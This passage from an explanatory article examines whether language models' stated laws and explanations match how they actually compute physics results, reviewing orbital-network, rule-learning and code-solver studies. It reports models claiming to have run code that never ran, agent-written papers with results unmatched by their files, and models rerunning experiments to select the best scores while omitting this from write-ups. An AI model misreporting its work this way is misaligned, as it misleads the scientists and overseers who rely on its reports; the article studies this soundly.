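The researchers then *fine-tuned* the network (trained it further on a new task) to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its star. By Newton's law, this force is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For the planets of our solar system, the researchers supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the forces at the other points poorly.

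In a larger test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force in 9,000 simulated systems, then applied symbolic regression to five samples of 1,000 predictions each for other systems. The search could use up to 20 symbols and had all the operations needed for Newton's law, but it returned the formulas in the table instead.

| Source | Force is proportional to | Missing from the formula |
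|---|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² | nothing |
| Sample 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) | m₁ |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) | m₂ and r |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | m₂ and r |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | m₂ |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) | m₁ and r |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. A more cautious reading is that no short formula describes its forces. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, and symbolic regression returns its best candidate even when nothing fits well. The formulas for samples 2 and 5 each depend on one mass, and in one of them that mass must be the planet's. A planet's mass never exceeds 0.001 in these simulations, and either formula is nearly constant at such small values. Some of the differences between the formulas in the table may therefore come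 from symbolic regression rather than the network.

The search did recover Newton's law, in all five samples, from a comparison model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, so the method can find the law when the predictions follow it. But the comparison model predicted each force by finding the two most similar cases in its data and combining their forces. It never multiplied two masses or divided by a squared distance. An explanation saying that it applied Newton's law would have passed the test but been unfaithful.

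The task was also partly unfair, because positions reveal very little about a planet's mass. A light planet and a heavy one at the same distance from the same star follow almost the same orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motion depends noticeably on both masses, and the search still returned a wrong law, F ∝ m₁/e^r. In the test on our solar system, they scaled the forces in each orbit so that the largest was 1, which meant the network didn't need the masses. Missing information about mass therefore can't explain the whole failure.

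### Language models that can recite the law

The orbital network's training data contained no physics text. General language models were trained on a lot of it and can state Newton's law when asked, so Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five simulated systems, they gave the models a planet's position at 450 moments and the size of the force at 10 of them, and asked for the size of the force at the other 440. They told the models in the prompt that the planet was orbiting a sun, but called the forces only "outcomes".

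Most of the results were poor. The formulas fitted to them were simpler than those for the orbital network, though Vafa and colleagues warn that this may be due to differences in set-up.

The task is easy for anyone who spots the pattern. In the paper's example prompt, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) when the outcome is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵, and at (−26.04, −7.08) when it is 2.909 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying each outcome by r², the squared distance from the sun, gives about 0.0212 both times. The remaining outcomes are therefore about 0.0212/r², or 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ at the last position, (−20.28, −15.66).

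The models may not have recognised the outcomes as forces, and they might have used Newton's law if the prompt had said what the outcomes were. The experiment is small, and all three models date from 2025, but it shows that a model that can state a law may not use it to predict numbers that obey it. If a model added "by Newton's law of gravitation" to such predictions, a reader could not assume that the numbers followed that law.

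### Fitting ellipses instead of computing forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbital network failed because of how Vafa and colleagues set it up. One problem was that the setup divided coordinates into 7,000 bins. Each bin starts training with its own random list of numbers, so the lists for neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than those for distant bins. The network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

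Liu and colleagues found that the network Vafa and colleagues released had learned only roughly where its coordinate bins lie in space. A probe could read each coordinate from the lists of numbers representing its bins with an R² of about 0.86. When they plotted a circular orbit using these lists, it appeared as four blurred clusters. A network that can't locate a planet accurately can't calculate its distance from the star, or therefore the force. Using fewer bins helped. In their smaller experiments on sine waves, a network with twice as many bins needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

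The alternative is to give the network the coordinates directly as numbers. Vafa and colleagues found that this worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that small errors in each predicted position carried over into the next one, until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle imperfect input. With this change, direct coordinates gave more accurate orbits than bins for every amount of training data they tried.

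Even then, what the network learned depended on how many past positions it could read. Liu and colleagues used probes to look in the hidden states for the force and for the geometry of the orbit, such as the length and width of the ellipse.

| Past positions available | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

With 100 positions, a network can do what the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton, which is to fit an ellipse to the past path and continue the curve. With only two, it can use the following rule, where a is the acceleration (the force per unit of mass) and Δt is the time between positions:

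next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a·Δt²

The first two terms use the two positions to continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the last term uses the acceleration to bend the path toward the star.

The network with the longer history predicted orbits more accurately, although its method was less Newtonian. Liu and colleagues attribute its greater accuracy to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two nearby points.

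A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain a quantity, but not that the network uses it. Every orbit in this dataset had a star of the same strength, so the force depended only on the planet's position, and the experiment can't show whether a network would learn the role of mass. Liu and colleagues point out that their networks contain the force only implicitly and don't output Newton's equation. Testing whether a network uses the force would require changing it inside the network. A later section covers such interventions, including a study of the numerical methods that networks use for a mass on a spring.

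A network might say that gravity pulls a planet toward its star and that this determines where the planet goes next. That correctly explains the planet's motion, but it would be a false account of how the network predicted the next position if the network had fitted an ellipse. Fitting a formula to the predicted positions wouldn't expose the error. The true orbit follows Newton's law, so accelerations calculated from accurate predictions follow it too, whether the network computed a force or fitted an ellipse.

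The difference would matter if a second star passed close to the planet. A model that computes forces could add the new star's pull, but one that continues an ellipse would keep predicting the old orbit. Liu and colleagues expect models that have learned the mechanism to handle unfamiliar cases like this better, though they present this as speculation.

### What fine-tuning can reveal

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model to predict forces because a new task can distinguish between models that make the same original predictions. But fine-tuning changes the network, so the forces it then predicts show how it learns a new task and only indirectly how it had computed positions. They describe their method as testing how a model learns, in contrast to methods that examine what its fixed hidden states contain.

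A network that already calculated forces to predict positions should need few examples to learn to report them. Vafa and colleagues also tested this idea more broadly. They fine-tuned the orbital network separately on 100 small datasets, in which the answer was always a simple combination of a planet's position, velocity and mass. The resulting networks often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in similar states. In the board game Othello, networks that scored better on this kind of test tended to learn new tasks about the board more accurately, although the strength of the correlation ranged from 0.46 to 0.97 depending on the task and the measure.

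Still, a network might calculate forces in a form that fine-tuning overwrites or fails to pick up, so inaccurate forces after fine-tuning are inconclusive evidence about the original computation. Liu and colleagues probed this network without any fine-tuning, and their results also suggest that it lacked the accurate distances that Newton's law requires. Together, the two studies make it unlikely that this network predicted orbits by computing Newtonian forces, but they don't show that transformers can't learn to do so.

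The Othello experiments suggest that such networks instead learn what they need to predict the next step. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reproduce the board from a list of moves, it often put pieces on the wrong squares, but its board often allowed the same legal next moves as the true board. The network had originally been trained to predict the next move, and it had kept enough information about the board to do that. An orbital network likewise only has to keep what it needs to predict the next position.

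These orbital networks don't write explanations, so applying the result to explanations is an inference. It is reasonable for a model like the solver Negrini and colleagues built, which generates text in a separate branch. If such a model learned orbits from data and descriptions from physics textbooks, it would probably write that gravitational force determines the motion, whether its numerical branch computed forces or fitted ellipses.

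### Stating a rule and applying it

Experiments can directly compare the rule a language model states with its predictions. In an early study with encouraging results, *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions, such as x + 14 and x/3 rounded down. Each function had a meaningless six-letter name, and each training example gave its output for a single number. They then asked the model what each function computed, without showing it any examples or letting it write out its reasoning. The model could define most of the simple functions, even though its training had never included a definition. It had more trouble with functions that both multiply and add.

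In a harder version, each model learned a mixture of two unnamed functions. If the functions were x − 1 and 3x, for example, a model might see −9 followed by −10 in one case and by −27 in another. The models reproduced the mixture almost perfectly, but when they had to pick the two functions from a list, they did poorly, though better than the baseline. Even a correct definition, such as x + 14, doesn't show how the model computes its outputs.

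A model can also state a wrong rule that fits some of the examples. *Patterns Over Principles* (2025) gave a model examples of addition in base 7 or base 9 and asked for the rule. In some failures, the model said the rule was ordinary addition plus a constant. In base 7, 15 + 24 = 42, because 5 + 4 makes one group of seven with two left over. Ordinary addition gives 39, so "add 3 to the ordinary sum" works here and whenever only the last digits produce a carry. It fails for 12 + 13, which is 25 in both base 7 and base 10.

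*Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) measured how far language models' predictions depart from the rules they state. The researchers gave four models 100 or 200 examples of cases that did or didn't satisfy a hidden rule. Each case had seven or eight attributes with the values low, medium or high, and the rule depended on only a few of them. The models classified new cases directly and also stated a rule, which the researchers applied to the same kind of cases.

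The models' direct predictions were right 67% to 83% of the time, but the rules they stated were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. In a paired comparison, applying the stated rule reversed about a third of the correct predictions. The models usually listed nearly every attribute as relevant. The examples contained enough information to identify the rule, so ambiguity doesn't explain the failure. These rules are not numerical laws, but a scientist would have the same problem if a model predicted a material's strength well and then named every measured property as a cause.

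Liu, Wan and Liu found the opposite failure when they fine-tuned a smaller model only to state rules. It then stated 96% of them correctly, but its score on direct predictions fell from 64% to 50%. Training on both tasks together gave scores of 97% for stating rules and 98% for predictions. It seems that a model can learn to do both, but learning to state a rule doesn't by itself teach it to apply the rule. Even high scores on both tasks don't show whether the model uses the rule it states to make its predictions.

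Supplying the correct rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it either. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* asked Llama-3.1-70B whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. One version of the prompt included a rule for the model to follow, which was to assume that they were, read from left to right, and change its answer at the first exception. This improved accuracy on short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed as the sequences grew longer. The model could therefore state this correct rule alongside a wrong answer without having followed it.

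Stating and applying a rule are still related abilities. In *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), which tested rule learning in text games, models that stated the rules better also tended to complete the tasks more efficiently. The correlation was 0.54 for models and 0.85 for people. A correct statement is therefore some evidence that a model can act on a rule, but weaker evidence than for a person.

Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to real science in *DiscoverPhysics*. They asked 11 models to discover the laws of 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, such as hidden particles or forces that change over time. Each model chose experiments, studied the results, and submitted both an explanation in words and a program that predicts how particles move.

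GPT-5.5's programs had the lowest prediction error. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average explanation score, but the difference between its 0.61 and GPT-5.5's 0.59 is within the margin of error. With more than four rounds of experiments, GPT-5.5's prediction error kept falling, but its explanations didn't improve significantly. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as the model settling on a law early and then adjusting the law's parameters.

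Both scores measure agreement with the true physics. A judge model compared each explanation with a description of the simulated world. As with the solver that Negrini and colleagues built, neither score compares a model's explanation with the program that model submitted. That comparison would show whether the stated law was the one that produced the numbers.

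## Does running the calculation in code settle the question?

When a model writes a program and a computer runs it, readers can see from the code how the number was computed and rerun it to check. This is much better evidence than written reasoning, but it covers only the step from the program to the number. The model may misdescribe the code or write a program that solves a different problem from the one the user posed, and models sometimes report calculations that no computer ran.

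### Why a program can account for a number

Suppose a user again asks for the position at t = 4 of a Burgers shock with u = 3 on the left and u = 1 on the right. The model writes `speed = (3 + 1) / 2` and `position = speed * 4`, and an *interpreter*, the software that runs the code, returns 8. The interpreter computes the answer only from this code, whereas a model can bypass its written working. Changing the 2 in the first line to 4 makes the interpreter return 4. Each line affects the answer and nothing outside the program does, which meets the causal requirements that Barez and colleagues set for a faithful explanation.

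Researchers introduced this division of labour in late 2022, in methods called *program-aided language models* and *program of thoughts*. They mainly wanted better accuracy, because models often set up a problem correctly and then made arithmetic mistakes. In tests of program-aided language models, putting much larger numbers into school word problems reduced accuracy sharply for written reasoning but far less for programs.

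In early 2023, Lyu and colleagues introduced a method aimed at faithfulness, which they called *faithful chain-of-thought*. Their model translated a question into a mixture of code and plain-language comments, and a separate solver computed the answer from the code. As they acknowledged, this guarantees only that the answer follows from the code, and how the model arrived at the code remains hidden. The solver also ignores the comments, so the answer would be the same even if a comment read "multiply by the right-hand value" above a line that multiplies by the time.

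### How current systems choose a method

Language models now do much of their work on differential equations by writing or configuring programs. *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (Wan, Zhang and Sun, 2026) reviews dozens of systems. Some set up existing simulation software, such as the fluid-dynamics package OpenFOAM, and others write a solver from scratch. In both cases an ordinary numerical program computes the solution, while the language model reads the error messages and revises the code or settings.

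Du, Sun and Yang (2026) describe one such system in *AutoNumerics*. It uses several *agents*, language models that each have a task and can act on the results. One agent turns the user's request into an equation with starting and boundary conditions. Others propose ten numerical methods and rank them, and the system writes programs for the best five. It runs each program first on a coarse grid, where finding mistakes takes little computation, and then on a fine grid, where it treats failures as instability and adjusts the time step. If repairs keep failing, it discards the code and starts again.

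On a standard Burgers problem, AutoNumerics had a relative error of about 0.002%, compared with 0.03% for an earlier code-writing system that used the same language model, GPT-4.1. AutoNumerics did badly on some harder equations, with errors of 61% on a fourth-order problem and 98% on a five-dimensional one.

The resulting solvers, which Du, Sun and Yang call transparent, are far easier to inspect than a neural network. The choice of method is less transparent. After the runs, a separate agent writes a theoretical analysis of the best-performing method. It might explain that Fourier methods, which build a solution out of waves, suit problems with repeating boundaries. That is correct, and AutoNumerics did consistently choose Fourier methods for such problems, but the analysis explains the choice after the fact. A faithful explanation would have to include the scores GPT-4.1 gave each proposal,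 which came from forward passes that nobody examined, and the measured errors that separated the finalists. AutoPDE, a system described by Wan and colleagues, keeps each choice explicit and revises it after pilot runs, which at least records the evidence the system had when it chose.

The choice can decide whether the answer is right. Here are two simple ways to advance the Burgers equation by one time step, where u_i is the value in grid cell i, Δx is the width of a cell and Δt is the length of the step:

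conservative: new u_i = u_i − (Δt/Δx)(u_i²/2 − u_{i−1}²/2)

non-conservative: new u_i = u_i − (Δt/Δx) · u_i · (u_i − u_{i−1})

For smooth solutions, the two methods give nearly the same results on a fine grid. For the jump from 1 to 0, the conservative method moves the shock at the correct speed of 0.5. The non-conservative method never moves it, because neighbouring values are equal to the left of the jump and u_i is zero to the right, so every change is zero. The program runs without an error but puts the shock at x = 0 when t = 2, instead of at x = 1.

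The code fully explains that wrong answer, and working through one step by hand shows why the jump stays still. If the model adds that a shock moves at the average of the two values, that statement is correct but neither solution-consistent nor faithful.

### Programs that run but solve the wrong equation

A program can also contain a different equation from the one the user intended. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect this for MOOSE, an open-source simulation package that engineers use for problems such as heat flow in nuclear reactors. A MOOSE user lists building blocks called *kernels* in an input file, and each kernel contributes a known term to the equation. Song and colleagues' software looks up every kernel in a table and rebuilds the equation from the file, along with its boundary conditions, starting values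 and treatment of time, without using a language model.

Suppose a user wants to know how heat spreads through a plate with a heater in it. The intended equation has one term for change over time, one for diffusion and one for the heater. If the file is missing only the kernel for change over time, the rebuilt equation describes the plate's final, steady temperature.

The software then compares the rebuilt equation with a reference, item by item, and calculates a score:

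score = 1 − (total weight of failed checks) / (total weight of all checks)

With five equally weighted checks, one failure would give a score of 0.8. The actual weights are larger for errors in the equation's structure than for errors in individual parameters.

Song and colleagues tested three main models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 220 problems for which experts had written reference files. When the models could revise their files using only error messages, 74% to 83% of the files ran. This includes simulations known only to have shown no error after two seconds. But 39% to 40% of all 220 cases ran with a score below 0.85, so about half of the files that ran had substantially wrong physics. When the models instead received a list of the mismatches, the share that ran with a low score fell to between 28% and 31%.

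Repairing a program can change the problem it solves. If a block in the file refers to a property that the file doesn't define, the model may delete the block. This removes the error message, but if the block held the term for change over time, the simulation now computes a steady state. A summary that still describes heat spreading through the plate would match the user's request but not the run. Song and colleagues point out that language models may explain the governing physics correctly and still leave terms out of the code, so a good explanation is poor evidence that the program is right.

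The comparison can also miss or understate errors. Of the imperfect files that models wrote without feedback, 12.5% had errors only in coefficients or material properties, and these files scored 0.94 on average. The score doesn't cover errors from the numerical method, such as the one that keeps the Burgers shock from moving. Outside the benchmark there is no expert reference, so the software compares the file with a language model's interpretation of the request. If the model misread the request, the file can match that misreading perfectly.

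AutoNumerics has a similar weakness. When no exact solution is available, it relies on the *residual*, the amount by which a solution fails to satisfy the equation. Each generated program must calculate its own residual, so a program with the wrong sign in both the solver and the residual could report a very small residual despite solving the wrong equation.

### Can a model explain what a program does?

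A scientist who doesn't want to read the code can ask a model to explain it, but then has to trust another explanation. In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested how well models recover the physics from a program. They collected 32 short Python solvers, eight each for the heat, wave, Burgers and Navier–Stokes equations (the last describe the flow of fluids with friction). For each solver they made a faulty version that still runs, for example by reversing a sign or adding an extra term.

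They then presented four views of each system: the code, the equation, a description in words, and the *trajectory*, a table of the numbers the solver produces over time. Either all four agreed or the researchers had corrupted exactly one. Eight open-weight models had to decide whether the views agreed and, if not, name the one that was wrong.

The models reported a disagreement in 47% of the sets in which all four views agreed. The rate rose only to 63% in the sets with corrupted code, and that figure includes cases in which they blamed the wrong view. They did better when the trajectory came from the faulty solver, reporting a disagreement 88% of the time, perhaps because that solver's numbers often grow without limit.

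When the code was corrupted, the models identified the trajectory as the corrupted view in 21% of cases, although its numbers came from the correct solver. The models also relied partly on the names in the code. Replacing informative names with meaningless ones such as "foobar1", which doesn't change what a program computes, lowered the rate at which models identified the corrupted view by 4 percentage points. The drop was 7.9 points when the corrupted view was the faulty solver's trajectory, although the renaming didn't change the trajectory.

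In a second experiment, two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, read a solver's code and judged whether the solver was physically valid. They could then take up to six actions to run the code, modify it or analyse its output before revising their judgement. Running code helped the weaker model most. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its extended thinking turned off, gained 9.3 percentage points in accuracy. Gemini 3.7 Flash, on its high thinking setting, was already right 93% of the time and gained 1.9 points.

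Misleading comments caused many errors. The researchers replaced each program's comments with ones from a solver for a different equation. With thinking off, Gemini 2.5 Flash then accepted only 25% of the valid programs, even after running code.

The explanations were often worse than the verdicts. When a model correctly called a solver invalid, Berman and colleagues checked whether its explanation identified the actual fault.

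| Model and setting | Missed every real fault | Made a false claim about the code |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, high thinking | 31% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, low thinking | 0% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, high thinking | 0% | 3.2% |

The researchers reversed a subtraction in one Burgers solver, in the line that calculates how fast u changes. With thinking off, Gemini 2.5 Flash ran the code and saw that the solution had broken down, but blamed the calculation of the shock speed, which was correct. A scientist who followed this explanation would have changed a working line and left the error in place. Gemini 3.7 Flash found the reversed subtraction just by reading the code.

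The stronger model also missed an extra force in the equation of a faulty wave solver, and accepted the solver after finding that the saved numbers matched its expectations. Its test used output from the faulty simulator and didn't address the fault. In preliminary trials, a model rewrote a solver, introduced a defect, and then reported the defect as part of the original, so Berman and colleagues showed the models the original code again before they gave a final answer.

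Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the explanations. A human expert checked 20 of them and agreed with the grader on whether the explanation named a real fault in 19 cases, and on whether it made a false claim in 18. In both disagreements about false claims, the grader found one in Gemini 2.5 Flash's explanation and the expert didn't, so the 21% may be slightly too high. The solvers were textbook examples averaging 58 lines, and the models were explaining programs they hadn't written. Research code is longer and usually less tidy, so the same models may explain it less well.

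### Calculations that never ran and numbers from the wrong run

A reply can present code and a number when no program ran. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code. The model often claimed to have run Python programs anyway. In one conversation, it claimed to have done a calculation on a MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. In another, it offered a large prime number and described the test that had confirmed it. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, the model attributed the error to a copying mistake.

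Transluce found false claims of this kind more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in its other chat models. It suggested that this could be partly because the system removed the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, so when the user asked how the model had got the answer, it had no record to consult. The code in such a reply can be sensible even if it didn't produce the number. Running the code will usually expose a guessed result, but not if the guess happens to be right.

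Many current systems run code, but their reports can still differ from what they ran. For example, AutoNumerics may repair a program several times or replace it, so a description based on the original plan could fail to match the code that produced the number.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in 117 computer science papers that three AI agents had researched and written on their own. Two of the researchers compared each paper with the agent's code and logs. The reported results didn't match the files in 5% of papers by Codex (using GPT-5.4), 31% by Claude Code (using Opus 4.6) and 77% by Kimi Code (using K2.5). An automated reviewer that saw only the text gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45, about the same as the 5.42 for human submissions to a leading conference. Reviewers who could also see the files scored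 Claude Code's papers 0.85 points lower.

A mismatched number may be a real result attached to the wrong claim. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traced 256 numerical claims from 18 agent-written papers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. For example, if a paper gives the error of a Burgers solver as 2%, the 2% might come from the heat equation. Searching the files for the reported value is a poor test because it would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misplaced numbers.

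A report can also mislead even when each number comes from the run it names. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a better way to train language models. Both struggled, repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If a useless method scores 50 on average and its runs vary with a standard deviation of 1, the best of ten runs will score about 51.5.

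The models' working showed that both knew selecting the best runs would inflate their scores. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also explained their new mechanisms at length, although the mechanisms had little effect. Owen and Bye consider the write-ups misleading rather than directly untrue. As explanations of the scores, both were incomplete, because the scores came partly from selecting the best runs.

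### Records that let a reader check a report

To compare a report with a run, a reader needs more than the final code. The table lists the main records and what a reader can check with each. A *random seed* is a number that fixes a program's random choices so that a second run can repeat them.

| Record | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the code | whether the method in the text is the method that ran |
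| Inputs, settings and random seeds | whether the run used the stated equation and values, and whether a rerun gives the same result |
| A log of every run, including failures | whether the run took place, and how many other runs the report leaves out |
| The original output files | whether the reported number matches the output |
| A link from each number to its run | whether the number belongs to the experiment in the text |

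The log has to come from the system that runs the code. A log written by the model itself doesn't show that any code ran, and o3 could have written a convincing one for the MacBook it made up. Similarly, Zhang, Wang and their team gave their AI reviewers read-only access to the files so that no reviewer could alter the evidence while checking it.

*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes a standard form for such records. Most files would get only an identifier and a *hash*, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file. The most important claims would get a fuller record that connects each one to its evidence and to the step where it was accepted. This is still a design, and its value depends on whether reviewers use the records and whether doing so saves them work.

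Software can already do part of the checking without special records. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that looks for each reported number in an agent's files and uses the surrounding words to judge whether it has found the right source. Of the 85 hand-labelled claims it approved, 78 were traceable. But it approved only about a quarter of all the claims it examined, and people could trace most of the rest, so a failed check is a reason to look more closely, not evidence that the number is false. A language model given the same evidence traced more of the valid claims but also accepted about three times as many misplaced numbers.

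Language models are rapidly getting better at finding errors in finished papers. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested them on evaluations of public policy. The share of errors the models found rose from about 30% to 99% in eighteen months, though the 99% came from papers that contained a single error. Results can still depend heavily on which model does the checking. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues used a second AI judge on 30 agent-written papers, it passed twice as many as the first judge.

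A report that matches its records shows where a number came from, but not whether the number is right. The non-conservative Burgers program would pass every check in the table if the report named its method and gave the shock's position as x = 0.

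## How can a scientist test an explanation without opening the model?

Many models return numbers without a program or run log, and most scientists can't inspect the models' internals. But they can change the input, collect the solutions and the texts, and check whether the two change together. As with the joint-output solver, the most informative runs are those where the solution is wrong. If the text still describes the correct behaviour in those runs, it probably doesn't come from the solution.

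### From sentences to calculations

Suppose a solver for the Burgers equation writes "A shock forms and travels at speed 0.5." This sentence contains two claims, and testing each one requires a rule that a program can apply to a list of numbers. A shock keeps its width while a rarefaction spreads, so the program can measure the distance over which u covers the middle 80% of the jump at t = 1 and t = 2. Both distances are a grid cell or two for a shock, but they are 0.8 and 1.6 for a rarefaction in which u rises from 0 to 1. To get the speed, the program finds where u passes its halfway value at each time and divides the distance between the two points by the time elapsed. The speed alone can't identify a shock, because the halfway value in that rarefaction also travels at 0.5.

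It's best to fix these rules before reading the texts, and to set aside solutions that fit neither description. Otherwise it is tempting to classify an unclear profile to match the text.

General statements about the equation contain nothing the program can check. Negrini and colleagues suggest adding a short prompt to their model's input to specify which property the text should cover. If the prompt asked for the type, position and speed of any front, the program would have much more to check.

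A language model can split longer explanations into single claims, but someone has to check the result. GPT-4 Turbo did the splitting in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Human annotators judged its splits 96% accurate for explanations of news summaries, but only 57% accurate for explanations of medical advice.

The next step is to calculate the quantity in each claim twice, once from the model's own solution and once from a trusted reference. Comparing the claim with the first result measures solution-consistency, and comparing it with the second measures correctness. The reference can be an exact formula or a conventional solver on a grid fine enough that refining it no longer changes the answer. The solver must also suit the problem, since the non-conservative method from the previous section leaves the shock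 at x = 0 however fine the grid is.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a joint-output model solves the Burgers equation for 400 different jumps, half of which should give shocks and half rarefactions. The text accompanying each solution names one of these two types. In 40 runs, the solution is of the wrong type. These numbers are invented.

| Runs | Text matches the model's solution | Text matches the true behaviour |
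|---|---|---|
| Solution has the right type (360) | 360 | 360 |
| Solution has the wrong type (40) | 6 | 34 |
| All runs (400) | 366 (91.5%) | 394 (98.5%) |

Both totals look excellent. But when the solution is wrong, the text describes it in only 6 of 40 runs, or 15%.

Only the 40 runs with wrong solutions can help show where the text comes from. In the other 360, a model would write "shock" beside a correct shock whether it read the type off its finished solution or only compared the two starting values. In the 40, a model that read the type off its solution would describe nearly all the solutions accurately, while a model that only compared the starting values would describe almost none. The rate of 15% is much closer to the result expected from comparing starting values.

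With only 40 informative runs, the 95% interval for the match rate is wide, from about 7% to 29%, but still far below what one would expect from a text based on the solution. Narrowing it to about 5 points either side would take roughly 200 wrong solutions, or 2,000 runs at this error rate. Accurate models are harder to test because they make fewer errors. If the solution were wrong in only 1% of runs, 400 runs would yield about four errors, and a text that matched none of them could still have a true match rate as high as 49%. It's more efficient to choose difficult inputs, such as coefficients outside the training range, with those results reported separately.

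The six matches also need an explanation, because all six of the text's mistakes fell among the 40 runs with wrong solutions, which would happen by chance less than once in a million times. The text may have depended partly on the solution, or the model may have misread the same difficult inputs when producing both. To distinguish these possibilities, a scientist could look for nearly identical inputs that the model solves correctly. If the text is still wrong on those inputs, the input is the more likely cause.

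A low rate doesn't prove that the text is unrelated to the computation. The network might identify a shock correctly and then smear it into a ramp in a later step. "A shock forms" would then faithfully describe the earlier step, although it contradicts the finished solution.

### Two baselines

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what a text written without using the solution would score. The simplest baseline is one fixed text for each family of equations. Suppose the 400 invented runs came from separate shock and rarefaction families, like those Negrini and colleagues used. The fixed texts would then match the true behaviour in every run and the model's solution in 360 runs, or 90%. The model's own texts scored 91.5%, only 1.5 points more.

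This baseline becomes a real test if each family includes both behaviours. For example, swapping the left and right values in half of the runs, without changing the equation, would make a fixed sentence wrong half the time.

For the second baseline, the scientist shuffles the texts so that each is paired with the solution from another run. In the invented example, agreement would fall from 91.5% to about 50%. If 95% of the runs had produced shocks, shuffled texts would still agree with the solutions about 90% of the time, so a score of 91.5% would be unimpressive. Shuffling within a family is a stricter test. If it doesn't lower the score, the texts contain no usable information about individual runs.

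### Finding where the text and the solution switch

A scientist can look for errors where the solution's behaviour changes, rather than wait for them to appear. Suppose u falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over a distance w. The fluid at the top of the slope moves at speed 1 and the fluid at the bottom stands still, so the slope closes up into a shock at t = w. At t = 5, the solution is a jump if w is below 5 and a ramp of width w − 5 if w is above 5. The scientist raises w from 4 to 6 in steps of 0.1 and records where the solution changes from a jump to a ramp and where the written explanation stops mentioning a shock.

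If the solution and the text both switch at w = 5, both are right, and the sweep can't show whether they are linked. Suppose the solution switches too early, at w = 4.6. If the text switches at 5, it follows the equation, and between 4.6 and 5 it describes a jump that the solution doesn't contain. If the text also switches at 4.6, the two share an error that is unlikely to be a coincidence.

A second sweep can test what the text depends on. If u falls from 2 to 0, the slope closes twice as fast, so the switch should move to w = 10. If the text still switches at w = 5, it depends on the width but not the height. Many models choose words partly at random, so each run also needs several repeats or a setting that always picks the most probable token.

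*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* used a related test on models that answer a question and give a reason. It added random noise to the numbers that represent the input and checked whether answers and reasons broke down at the same noise level. On a set of common-sense questions, both held up at a noise variance of 15 and broke down at 20. But at 20 the model no longer produced sensible sentences, and two unconnected models given the same noisy input would probably have failed together too. A sweep is more informative because every input remains a valid problem.

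### Known relations between runs

A scientist can sometimes know how two solutions are related without knowing either one. If we add 1 to u everywhere in the Burgers problem, everything travels 1 unit per second faster, so the shock speed rises from 0.5 to 1.5. A speed stated in the text must rise by the same amount. If the text gives 0.5 both times, at least one of the two texts is wrong.

Software engineers call this *metamorphic testing*. It is useful for scientific programs, whose correct output is often unknown. For example, a tester may not know the sine of an unusual angle x, but can still check that the program returns the same value for x and 180° − x.

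A wrong method can obey some relations, so the choice of relation matters. The table applies three relations to the jump from 1 to 0 and compares the correct speeds with those from two faulty models in earlier examples. One model halves the left-hand value to get the speed, and the other uses the left-hand value itself.

| Change to the starting values | Required effect on speed | Correct | Halves the left value | Uses the left value |
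|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to u everywhere | rises by 1 | 0.5 → 1.5 | 0.5 → 1 (fails) | 1 → 2 |
| Double u everywhere | doubles | 0.5 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | 1 → 2 |
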